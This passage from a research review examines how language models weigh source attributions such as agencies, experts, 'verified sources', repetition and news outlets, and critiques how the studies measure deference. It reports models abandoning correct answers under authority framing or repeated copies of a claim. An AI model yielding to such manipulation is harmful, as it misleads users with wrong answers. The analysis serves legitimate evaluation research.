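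The subtraction cancels the model's bias toward the first table, but that bias still limits how much the source can change the result, since a probability of 0.80 can rise by at most 0.20. Models with stronger order biases showed weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4), so the published preferences may be underestimates.

All 13 models favored a table with any source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above individuals, whether private or on social media. In the combined ranking, government came first, then newspapers, then individuals.

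Schuster and colleagues also added "Can't be answered" as a third option. Most models seldom chose it, even though nothing in the tables showed which one was right. OLMo-2 32B gave it a probability of 0.2%, while Qwen2.5 32B, the most cautious model without sources, gave it 59% without them and 46% with them. Eleven models produced the same ranking as in the forced choice. Changing the wording of the instruction had a larger effect. After one rewording, only nine models ranked both kinds of institution first, and when the prompt drew less attention to sources, models favored tables with a source less strongly.

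The models may have favored the government source because it was likely to have the right information, rather than because they defer to government. The researchers matched the agency to the subject, so a civil registry supplied the details about people. A registry is more likely to have a correct date of birth than a newspaper, and much more likely than a stranger on social media. Academic titles such as "Dr." gave individuals only a slight advantage, and a doctorate has no bearing on whether someone knows Sarah Kim's date of birth. Attributing the date to an irrelevant agency, such as a fisheries board, would show how much of the government source's advantage comes from its official status alone.

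Using invented sources removes the party reputation of any particular newspaper, but newspapers in general may still have one. Democrats have far more confidence in journalists than Republicans do, and a model could have absorbed either side's attitude to newspapers as a group. Results from invented sources also may not carry over to real agencies, because a model would respond partly to those agencies' reputations.

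### Repeating a claim

Repetition was enough to overturn the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media and strengthened the social media side in three ways:

| Social media side | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single copy | 6.2 points |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 points |

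Whenever the social media version of the table appeared twice, all 13 models favored it over the government's, but they favored the government's version when the social media one appeared only once and was attributed to two users.

The models responded strongly to extra copies of the same text but only weakly to an independent report from another person. This is nearly the reverse of Bayesian updating, in which only the independent report would count as new evidence. Instructing the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of sources. Training worked better. When the researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to answer the same way with and without the repetition, and also told it to consider credibility, the effect of repetition fell by 78% when government competed with social media.

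Repetition can also be mistaken for deference outside experiments. If a chatbot's search returns an agency's page and three news stories that copy a claim from it, the chatbot may accept the claim because it appears four times rather than because the agency made it.

Asking models which sources they find credible is a poor substitute for these tests. Schuster and colleagues asked all 13 models about 15 contrasts between sources, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 of them, the model's stated preference matched its behavior in direction but was significantly stronger. In 38, the stated preference was the opposite of the behavior. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favored younger people over older people when resolving conflicts, but named older people as more credible when asked.

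### Professors, physicians and friends

Other experiments vary the credentials of an individual. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by one line in which a person of one of four ranks in the field endorsed either the correct answer or a wrong one. The clearest example is an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which got 54.3% of one set of medical questions right with no endorsement.

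| Who endorses an answer | Accuracy if the endorsed answer is right | Accuracy if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

The added line is the same in every row except for the rank, so the students control for the effect of hints in general. With the physician's endorsement, the two columns differ by 74 points. For the first-year student the difference is −11 points, so the model did slightly worse when the student was right than when the student was wrong.

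Other results are harder to interpret. Mammen and colleagues took each model's answers from the probabilities it gave the answer letters, and some models did little better than guessing. Qwen2.5 14B got 29.5% of the algebra questions right on its own, and 40.9% right when a professor endorsed a wrong answer. Deference to the professor should have lowered its accuracy, so the extra line must have affected the model in some other way. The researchers also conclude that reasoning models are just as susceptible to experts. But these models appear to have answered without first writing out their reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether reasoning would have protected them.

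In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared experts with friends and with other language models as sources. They took 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets, on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and ethics. Then they told four models that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or language models had all given the same answer. They picked that answer at random, so it was right about half the time.

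The tested models repeated a wrong answer to a reading question 36.5% of the time when nine experts gave it and 16.0% of the time when nine language models did. Friends had about as much influence as language models. The tested models got about 11% of the reading questions wrong on their own, so the experts added about 25 percentage points of error and the language models about 5. On the ethics questions, the tested models followed nine wrong experts 64% of the time and nine wrong language models 39% of the time.

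In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The four models rarely changed the answer they had given on their own, but when they did on a reading question, they moved toward the person's answer 91% of the time if the person was an expert and 40% of the time if the person was a friend.

For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure the change in log-odds, the logarithm of P(yes) / P(no). A change in log-odds corresponds directly to a likelihood ratio. On reading questions where the group was wrong, nine experts moved the log-odds toward their answer by 7.97 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. Nine language models moved the log-odds by 3.70 (a factor of about 40) and nine friends by 2.31 (a factor of about 10). If the nine members of each group answered independently, the likelihood ratio would be 2.4 per expert, 1.5 per language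 model and 1.3 per friend.

None of those ratios is unreasonable, because the model had no way to detect that the answers were random, and nine real experts who agree about a passage are usually right. The experiment shows that the word "expert" affects the model's answers, but showing that the model gives the word too much weight would also require varying the experts' reliability.

### A "verified source"

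More recent models also respond to authority, though not all of them do. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each trivia question, they attributed the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. Attributing it to the verified source overturned between 45% and 88% of initially correct answers in seven of the models. Neither attribution made the eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, more likely to give the wrong answer.

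The verified source influenced most of the models more than the user did, which is evidence that deference to sources is distinct from user sycophancy. Kumar and Chopra could also suppress one of these behaviors much more than the other in some open models by altering the models' internal activations. A hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer changed fewer answers than the verified source did in all five open models, so the effect doesn't come only from adding a note.

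But the note names no institution, and "verified" implies that somebody has checked the answer, which is a reason to believe it regardless of the source. A model that gave no weight to official titles might still respond to the word "verified".

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) attributed the same position on a moral dilemma to the model itself, the user or another AI. The attribution mattered much less in the five newer models than in the older ones, so a source effect found in a 2024 model may have shrunk or disappeared in its successors. The result doesn't contradict the large effects in GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, because these were moral positions with no institution behind them.

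### Nationality without office

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models each write 50 statements on each of 24 social and political topics, for a total of 4,800. The same models then rated how far they agreed with every statement under ten conditions. One condition named no author. The others named "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models. This produced 192,000 ratings.

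When no author was given, average agreement was above 90%. It fell in all four models when the author was given as "a person from China", and most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's average dropped by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was given as "a person" and 0% when the author was given as "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China.

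A general prejudice against China can't explain all the results. Grok 2 gave a statement supporting publicly funded universal healthcare 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA", because the statement did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale suggest that models expect people to share their government's position and then judge the statement from that position. If so, naming a country can make a model apply an official position even when the prompt mentions no official. The models may also have rated how well each statement suited its supposed author, in which case the zeros would not measure disagreement with the claim.

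The study can't be used to determine whether holding office matters, because none of the nine named authors was a public official or a public institution. Nationality alone may explain most of the change in agreement. If attributing a statement to "a person from China" brings agreement down to zero, attributing it to China's foreign ministry can't lower it further. To separate the effect of office from that of nationality, researchers would need to compare a ministry with a private citizen of the same country, using claims where the citizen's nationality leaves the rating between the extremes of the scale.

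### Party in the source's name

Real news outlets have both institutional standing and a partisan lean. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to choose one. The researchers then swapped the outlets' names between the articles. Most of the larger models tended to choose by name, so they chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favor any source made little difference.

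The models ranked CNN and the BBC high and Fox News low, which could reflect partisan lean, deference to outlets with a reputation for accuracy, or both. Comparing outlets that share a lean but have different records of accuracy would help separate the two. Khan and colleagues found that the models' preferences among scientific journals depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. As with the civil registry, some of what looks like deference to a prestigious name may be a sensible judgment about which source has expertise in the subject.

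Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, varied party more cleanly. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b play 791 personas and react to 1,075 anonymized posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. Each post appeared once without an author and once under each leader's name, regardless of who wrote it. On a scale from −1 to 1, naming Pedro Sánchez or Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by 0.10, and naming Santiago Abascal, of the radical right, lowered it by 0.19. Left-wing personas penalized Sánchez least, and right-wing personas penalized Feijóo least.

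Sánchez was prime minister as well as a party leader, so a model that deferred to office might have favored him over Feijóo, who led the opposition. There was no such preference overall, but a larger penalty for his party could have hidden a boost from his office. The study has no condition that names the Spanish government without naming Sánchez.

The most recent of the party experiments on leading commercial models is a study called *The Argument and the Letterhead*, which Loi (2026) summarizes in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*. Loi registered the design publicly in advance and collected 2,976 ratings of the strength of six short policy arguments under different organizations' names. GPT-6 Sol gave these average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, to two arguments about US AI policy:

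| Argument | From CODEPINK, an anti-war group | From College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

With GPT-6 Sol, College Republicans lead by 0.28 on the national security argument but trail by 0.02 on the civil rights argument. A general tendency to favor College Republicans would give them a similar advantage on both. Loi thinks the most likely reason for the difference is that the model rates an argument lower when it does not fit the organization. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed source effects that depended on the argument, while GPT-4o's source effects were small.

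A model can also rate an argument higher when it conflicts with the named source's known views. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for loosening Germany's limit on public debt at 0.65 without a source and 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism. Its stated reason was that his change of position made the argument more credible. Statements against a source's interests deserve extra weight for a similar reason, but Lindner had not actually made the argument.

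Loi acknowledges that the preregistered study did not vary political side independently of the organization. Every condition also named a source, so the results don't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or College Republicans' name raised it. And a model can rate an argument as strong without accepting its conclusion.

### Comparing the measures

The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because the studies measure different things. Suppose one source lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.60 and another lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45.

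| Measure | 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | 30 points | 10 points |
| Does the model's preferred answer change? | No | Yes |
| Factor by which the odds fall | 6 | 1.5 |

A study that counts changed answers would record an effect only for the second source, even though the first source's likelihood ratio was four times as large. The 45% to 88% that Kumar and Chopra report are rates of changed answers, so comparing them with the source preferences from the experiment with fictional registries can't show that newer models defer more. Agreement ratings differ from both measures, because a model may be grading a statement's style or its fit with the author.

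The studies also differ in what the source's name brings with it and in which models they tested.

| Study | Sources | What else the name may convey | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Invented agencies, newspapers and individuals | Access to the facts | 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters |
| Mammen and colleagues | Individuals of different ranks | Knowledge of the subject | 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters |
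| Bajaj and Tiganj | Experts, friends and language models | Knowledge of the subject | Four, including Grok 3 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B |
| Kumar and Chopra | A "verified source" or the user | That someone checked the answer | Eight, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Germani and Spitale | People from three countries, and language models | An expected national position | o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral |
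| Khan and colleagues | Real news outlets, journals and shops | Party, for the news outlets | 12 mostly small models, including GPT-4.1 Mini |
| Yeste and colleagues | Three party leaders | Party, and office for one of them | gpt-oss-20b |
| Loi | Political and advocacy organizations | An expected political position | Six systems, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 |

Only the experiment with invented sources tests public agencies separately from party and nation. Its models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are too old and too small to represent the leading models of late 2026. The same is true of the models that rated the national statements and most of those that received the experts' endorsements. The results also don't show a simple trend to extrapolate from. Khan and colleagues found stronger source preferences in larger models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the verified source entirely.

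### Crossing institution with party

To separate an institution's authority from its politics, an experiment has to vary both. For example, the same factual claim could come from the health department of an invented US state or from one of the state's residents. The department could answer to a Democratic or a Republican governor, and the resident could support either party. Suppose a model agrees with the claim at these invented rates:

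| | Democratic | Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Health department | 70% | 50% |
| Resident | 45% | 45% |

In the crossed design, the department's authority adds 25 points under a Democratic governor and 5 under a Republican one, which shows that this model defers mainly to departments that answer to Democrats. An experiment that never mentioned party might report an effect near the average of 15 points, and its readers would think that the model deferred moderately to health departments in general. An experiment that used only residents would find no partisan effect.

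The claims also need to vary, since GPT-6 Sol's ratings show that a source's effect can depend on the claim attributed to it. Half the claims should be left-coded and half right-coded, and each source should affirm a claim in one version and deny it in another. That makes eight versions of each claim, plus a ninth with no source to show whether naming a source raises or lowers the rating. With 500 claims, each in both answer orders, the experiment would take 9,000 prompts, less than a twentieth of the number of ratings Germani and Spitale collected.

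No known study had used this design by December 2026. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' answers can also shift with the asker's employer, so the prompt would have to make clear that the health department is the source of the claim, not the asker's employer.

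## Experiments on whether deference follows reliability

A source effect shows that naming a source changed a model's answer, but not that the change was a mistake. By the Bayesian standard, a model should shift its answer more toward that of a source that is usually right. To tell good deference from bad, researchers need to measure how often the model adopts the source's answer when the source is right and how often it does so when the source is wrong.

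Suppose a source disagrees with two models on many questions and is right on half of them. Model A adopts 90% of the source's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Model B adopts 60% of each. Both models defer 60% of the time, but only model A tracks reliability, meaning that it defers more when the source is likely to be right.

If r is the share of disagreements in which the source is right, then

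overall deference = r × (rate when right) + (1 − r) × (rate when wrong).

| | Source right | Source wrong | Overall, r = 20% | Overall, r = 50% | Overall, r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% | 42% | 60% | 84% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model A has a higher deference score than the other model when the source is reliable and a lower score when it is unreliable. A model with a high score can therefore be the better one at distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones.

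Both rates require questions with known answers. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measures how far arguments shift nine models' positions on 107 disputed issues, but it doesn't treat any score as right or wrong because many of the issues have no agreed answer.

A model can judge whether a source is right by checking its claim against what the model knows, or by considering the source's record and expertise. A model that only checked claims could reach model A's rates while trusting a crank as much as a statistics office.

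### Experts who always disagree

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, measured both rates. They gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant had given the opposite answer, but gave no reasons. In one version, they added that this assistant specialized in the field. Four newer models answered 250 questions with somewhat different prompts.

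The source always disagreed, so it was right exactly when the model's first answer was wrong. If a is the model's initial accuracy, b the rate at which it changes wrong answers and h the rate at which it changes right ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah.

Changing answers helps only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts at 90% accuracy has to change its wrong answers more than nine times as readily as its right ones. These are the results for the specialist:

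| Model | Changes a wrong answer (b) | Changes a right answer (h) | b/h | b/h needed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.2% | 16.9% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.1% | 23.3% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.6% | 10.2% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 15.5% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.6% | 11.4% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
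| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22.2% | 12.6% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0% | 7.1% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13.0% | 4.4% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 1.4% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

All nine models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, so their changes tracked the truth to some degree, but eight still lost accuracy. The ninth, Claude Opus 4.8, corrected four answers and made three new errors, which is too few changes to distinguish its gain from no change.

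These rates combine the effect of the specialist label with the effect of being contradicted at all. Subtracting the rates for the undescribed assistant isolates the label's effect. The label raised the share of changed answers by almost the same amount in Llama 3.1 8B (5.2 points) and Mistral 7B (5.0 points). But in Llama it added 4.3 points when the source was right and 5.4 when it was wrong, while in Mistral it added 16.8 and 3.4. Mistral, unlike Llama, deferred to the label more when the source was right, a difference that the overall effect does not show. The label lowered Llama's accuracy by 3.8 points and did not detectably lower Mistral's.

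The accuracy losses are weaker evidence about deference to real experts, because real experts don't contradict a model every time it answers. Suppose a specialist is right on 95% of questions, a model is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when only the specialist is right (0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of questions) or only the model is (0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%), so the specialist is right in 68% of disagreements. In the experiment, the "specialist" was right in only 10% to 17% of them. If that figure were 68%, GPT-4o mini would have a net gain of about 14 right answers per 100 disagreements at its measured rates. Tang and Lin acknowledge that whether a label should change a model's answer depends on how reliable such sources are.

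They also varied the prompt's description of the specialist's reliability. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4% of its answers when told the specialist "may be wrong", 7.8% when told nothing about reliability, and 8.8% when told the specialist had answered similar questions correctly in the past. For Grok 4.5 the figures were 4.0%, 8.0% and 12.0%. All five models in this test followed the same order, although mentioning past successes made a statistically significant difference in only two. The test measured how models respond to a description of reliability, because they had no record to check and the specialist was equally accurate in every version.

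In a further test, the specialist and the assistant with no description gave the same two-sentence argument. The specialist label still raised the share of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three older models and by an average of 2.0 points in the four newer ones.

### Instructions that trade one rate for the other

A developer who sees a high deference score may want to tell the model to keep its answer when others disagree. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested the drawbacks of doing so in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They told 23 open models that a group of other models unanimously gave a different answer. They measured resistance, the share of right answers a model keeps when the group is wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when the group is right.

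| Questions | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge, multiple choice) | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| GPQA (hard science, multiple choice) | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA (recall of facts, no options) | 17.8% | 94.3% |

The models answered only 9.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly on their own, so their tendency to accept other answers is understandable, even though they did very poorly when judged by resistance alone.

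Five instructions for reducing conformity all made the models more resistant and less receptive, in roughly the same proportion. The strongest, an existing method called Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. It is therefore a net benefit only if the group is right in fewer than 7.9 / (7.9 + 15.3) = 34% of disagreements. Hussain and Nielbo wrote another instruction specifically to avoid this tradeoff, asking the model to decide on the merits and favor neither side, but it still raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

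Hussain and Nielbo argue that an instruction gives the model no new information about who is right, so it can only make the model favor its own answer more and reject good corrections along with bad ones. Working through the question first, they argue, can add information. On MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that depend on recall, resistance rose by only 0.9 points and receptivity fell by 1.3. They drew this division after seeing the pattern across the three sets of questions, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but a rater who had only the written rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

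Tang and Lin's results fit this explanation. They told three models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. The number of right answers the models abandoned fell from 171 to 76, while the number of errors they corrected rose slightly, from 39 to 45. The models could check each proposed change against the excerpt, so they could resist more of the wrong changes and still accept the right ones. The instruction helped less in the test where the disagreeing assistant offered an argument, significantly reducing harmful changes in only one of seven models.

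The pressure in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment came from other models, so the size of its effect may not carry over to public agencies. The problem of missing information applies to agencies too. A model can check a statistical office's arithmetic, but it can't derive last month's unemployment rate. If a developer lowers the model's deference score on such claims by instructing it to be skeptical, the model will probably reject more true figures as well as more false ones.

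### Yielding when unsure

Models also yield more when they are unsure of their own answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, argue that researchers have wrongly counted all such yielding as sycophancy. They asked seven models the same multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of runs in which the model chose a given option. H is 0 if it always chooses the same one.

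They then let the model answer once more, suggested a new option and asked it to choose between the two. This is how often models switched:

| Questions | Average of seven models, H = 0 | Average, H > 0 | GPT-5.4, H = 0 | GPT-5.4, H > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
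| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

The largest difference was in Llama 3.3 70B, which switched answers on 7% of economics questions when it was consistent and 77% when it was not. Guo and colleagues call switching at H = 0 "pure sycophancy". They compare the remaining switching to the behavior of a person who is unsure and assumes someone else knows better. A Bayesian would show the same pattern, because the same evidence moves an uncertain estimate further than a confident one.

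However, neither category fully matches its name. A model that always gives the same diagnosis can be wrong every time, so it may still have good reason to listen to a physician. A sycophantic model would presumably also yield when it was unsure. Because the new option was always wrong, the experiment measured only how often models accepted wrong answers. It doesn't show whether uncertain models would have accepted right answers even more often.

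Still, the finding affects comparisons between models. Suppose two models both switch on 10% of questions when they are certain and 40% when they are uncertain. If the first is uncertain on 10% of questions and the second on 75%, their overall switch rates are 13% and 32.5%. The second appears far more deferential only because it is uncertain more often. These rates of uncertainty are realistic, since in some subjects Gemma 3 27B was uncertain on about 4% of questions and Olmo 3.1 32B on about 75%.

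Guo and colleagues also attributed the new option to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. On the economics questions, this made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B switch more often even when they were certain. The attribution affected GPT-5.4 mainly when it was uncertain, which is closer to Bayesian updating.

### From an anonymous Reddit user to the WHO

The experiments so far varied whether the source was right, but hardly varied how reliable it was. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied both the authority of a source and the quality of its evidence. They propose a score, Trust Elasticity, for how readily a model changes its answer.

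The experiment used 12 health claims. Four are clearly false, such as that childhood vaccines cause autism by disrupting brain development. Four overstate a real effect, such as that a ketogenic diet makes calorie counting largely obsolete. The other four are broadly defensible but worded in absolute terms, such as that walking 10,000 steps a day has no more benefit than walking 7,500.

A model first rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale and then wrote a counter-claim that contradicted its own view. The researchers presented the counter-claim with one of four sources and one of four kinds of evidence:

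| Level | Source (a) | Evidence (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anonymous Reddit user | Pilot study of 24 people with no control group |
| 2 | Dietitian at a community clinic | Survey of 380 people |
| 3 | Epidemiology professor at Johns Hopkins | Ten-year study of 12,400 people |
| 4 | World Health Organization | Randomized trial of 8,200 people, replicated by three laboratories |

The model then rated the original claim again. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations ten times and kept the most common rating. If s₀ is the first rating and s₁ the second,

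Trust Elasticity = d × (s₁ − s₀) / (a × e).

Here d is +1 if the first rating was 4 or lower and −1 if it was higher, so a positive score means that the model moved toward the counter-claim. These are the averages:

| Model | Clearly false | Overstated | Absolutist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.024 | 0.173 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.113 | 0.217 | 0.245 |
| Grok 3 | 0.169 | 0.407 | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.264 | 0.323 | 0.728 |

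Qi and Lerman conclude that models are nearly immune to persuasion on clearly false claims but open to it on other claims. In Qwen and Llama, the size of the score correlated only weakly with the models' internal uncertainty (0.18 and 0.19).

Dividing by a × e makes the score hard to interpret. The WHO citing the pilot study and the Reddit user citing the randomized trial both have a divisor of 4, so the score can't show whether authority or evidence moved the model. It can also be high when neither did. A model that shifted by two points in all 16 combinations would average 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)² / 16 = 0.54. Grok 3 scored 0.54 on the ketogenic diet claim, though a more authoritative source never moved it further than a less authoritative one in the comparisons with weak evidence.

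The division also gives credulous models higher scores. A model that shifted by four points only for the Reddit user's pilot study would average 4/16 = 0.25, while one that shifted by four points only for the WHO's randomized trial would average (4/16)/16 = 0.016. The second model is much more discerning, but its score makes it look almost immovable. The near-immunity to false claims also depends partly on this division. In Qi and Lerman's plot of the undivided shifts, all four models move toward clearly false claims as authority rises, by one to two points when the source is the WHO.

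The main text and the appendix also conflict on which way the models moved. The main text reports that models moved toward the counter-claims on overstated and absolutist claims, with no consistent "backfire" (movement away from the counter-claims). The appendix describes strong backfire on many of the same claims, including a score of −6.00 for Llama on stretching before exercise when the Reddit user cited the pilot study.

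The definitions show that the main text is right. In that combination a × e is 1, so −6 must be the change in rating itself. On a seven-point scale, a rating can fall six points only by going from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so Llama completely reversed its view, which is persuasion. The appendix evidently describes the change before multiplying by d. With the sign corrected, only 5 of the 48 averages for a given model and claim are negative, and the lowest is −0.16. The same correction means that persuasion on absolutist claims grew with authority, whereas the appendix reports that backfire did.

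Even a corrected score would not separate good deference from bad. Because the models wrote the counter-claims, some were closer to the truth than the claims they contradicted. Qwen's counter-claim about the ketogenic diet was that calorie counting remains essential, and its counter-claim about stretching was that static stretching improves performance. Accepting either one raises the score, although the first is a correction and the second is an error. The evidence sentences also always report an association or causal link, even when the counter-claim denies one, as Qwen's did for blue-light glasses and eye strain.

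### What a record of successes counts for

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a prompt about an invented village where Oren and Teo forecast the river level every week for 20 weeks. The prompt included a log of each forecast beside the result, in which one of them was right 18 times and the other 10. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely various claims were to be true when one or the other endorsed them.

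If a model has no other information and takes the record at face value, it should give a new river forecast about 90 if it comes from the better forecaster and about 50 if it comes from the other, a gap of about 40 points. The second and third columns of results are for explanations of village events, such as a recurring fever attributed either to conditions in the goat pens or to the spirits of the burial ground.

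| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models gave more weight to the better forecaster, and Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the target. GPT-5's smaller gap may be partly due to miscounting. When asked how many forecasts the better forecaster got right, it answered 14.25 on average, which would imply a gap of about 21 points if its count for the other forecaster was correct.

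Five models also extended the record to natural causes but barely to spiritual ones. The spiritual claims may have started too low, between 0 and 7, for any endorsement to make much difference. Guan tested this by having the models answer as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist, which raised the starting ratings to between 26 and 63. The gap was still much smaller for spiritual causes than for natural ones in Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 (5 to 9 points against 25 or 26), and somewhat smaller in DeepSeek. The difference disappeared in Qwen, so its original result may have been due to the low starting ratings.

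The record may not be relevant to natural causes either, because someone who predicts rivers well may know nothing about fevers. GPT-5 and DeepSeek still gave it about as much weight on hidden natural causes as on new forecasts. When the better forecaster explained that he read a marked post in the water, his record became even less relevant to questions about goats. GPT-5's gap on natural causes then fell to 11.5 points, but Sonnet's stayed at 22.9 and Qwen's rose to 26.0. Guan never reveals the true causes, so nobody can score these responses as right or wrong.

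All six models trusted the forecaster less about natural causes when he credited a river spirit than when he credited the post, although his record was the same. In Haiku and Qwen, an appeal to intuition lowered trust at least as much, so the drop in those two models may have come from the lack of a checkable method rather than from the spirit.

The same reasoning applies to an agency. A good record of counting measles cases is strong evidence that its next count will be accurate, but weaker evidence that its views on what causes autism are correct. A high deference score would be reasonable on the first subject and possibly excessive on the second, and an average over both would hide the difference. The river record raised DeepSeek's ratings of real-world religious claims by 31.5 points, which is an extreme example of extending trust from one subject to an unrelated one.

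When the models had no track record for a source, they judged it partly by whether it suited the subject. In another of Guan's experiments, they rated vague New Age statements as more credible from a spiritual leader than from a scientist in 10 of 12 comparisons, whereas people in an earlier study had preferred the scientist. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models favored the scientist in 10 of 12. All the statements were meaningless, so these preferences reflect how well the speaker fit the vocabulary and don't show whether the models can recognize who is right.

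### Reliable news sites and popular ones

Outside an experiment, a chatbot rarely has a record of how often a source has been right, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this knowledge with 132 real news sites, using reliability scores that combine several existing ratings. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. Then they told the model that one of the sites had given an answer, which was the true number multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and asked again. They ran nearly 670,000 trials.

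The size of a model's update barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). This could be partly because questions with larger numerical answers produce larger updates whatever the source. But even when Ashkinaze and colleagues compared updates on the same question with the same multiplier, the more reliable site produced the larger update only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

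The models did little better at judging the claims themselves. They started with a wrong answer in 63.5% of trials. In 21.3% of all trials they then moved closer to the truth, and in 22.1% they moved further away. Larger and newer models judged claims better, and GPT-5 kept 92% of its right answers when a site contradicted them. But size and recency did not improve models' ability to distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones. A model can therefore come closer to model A's two rates by knowing more facts, without getting better at recognizing which sources to trust.

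In the experiment with invented agencies and newspapers, most models ranked institutions above individuals. Together, the two results suggest that models respond to broad types of source but hardly distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones of the same type. If so, a model that scores high on deference to newspapers may defer to the worst newspapers as well as the best.

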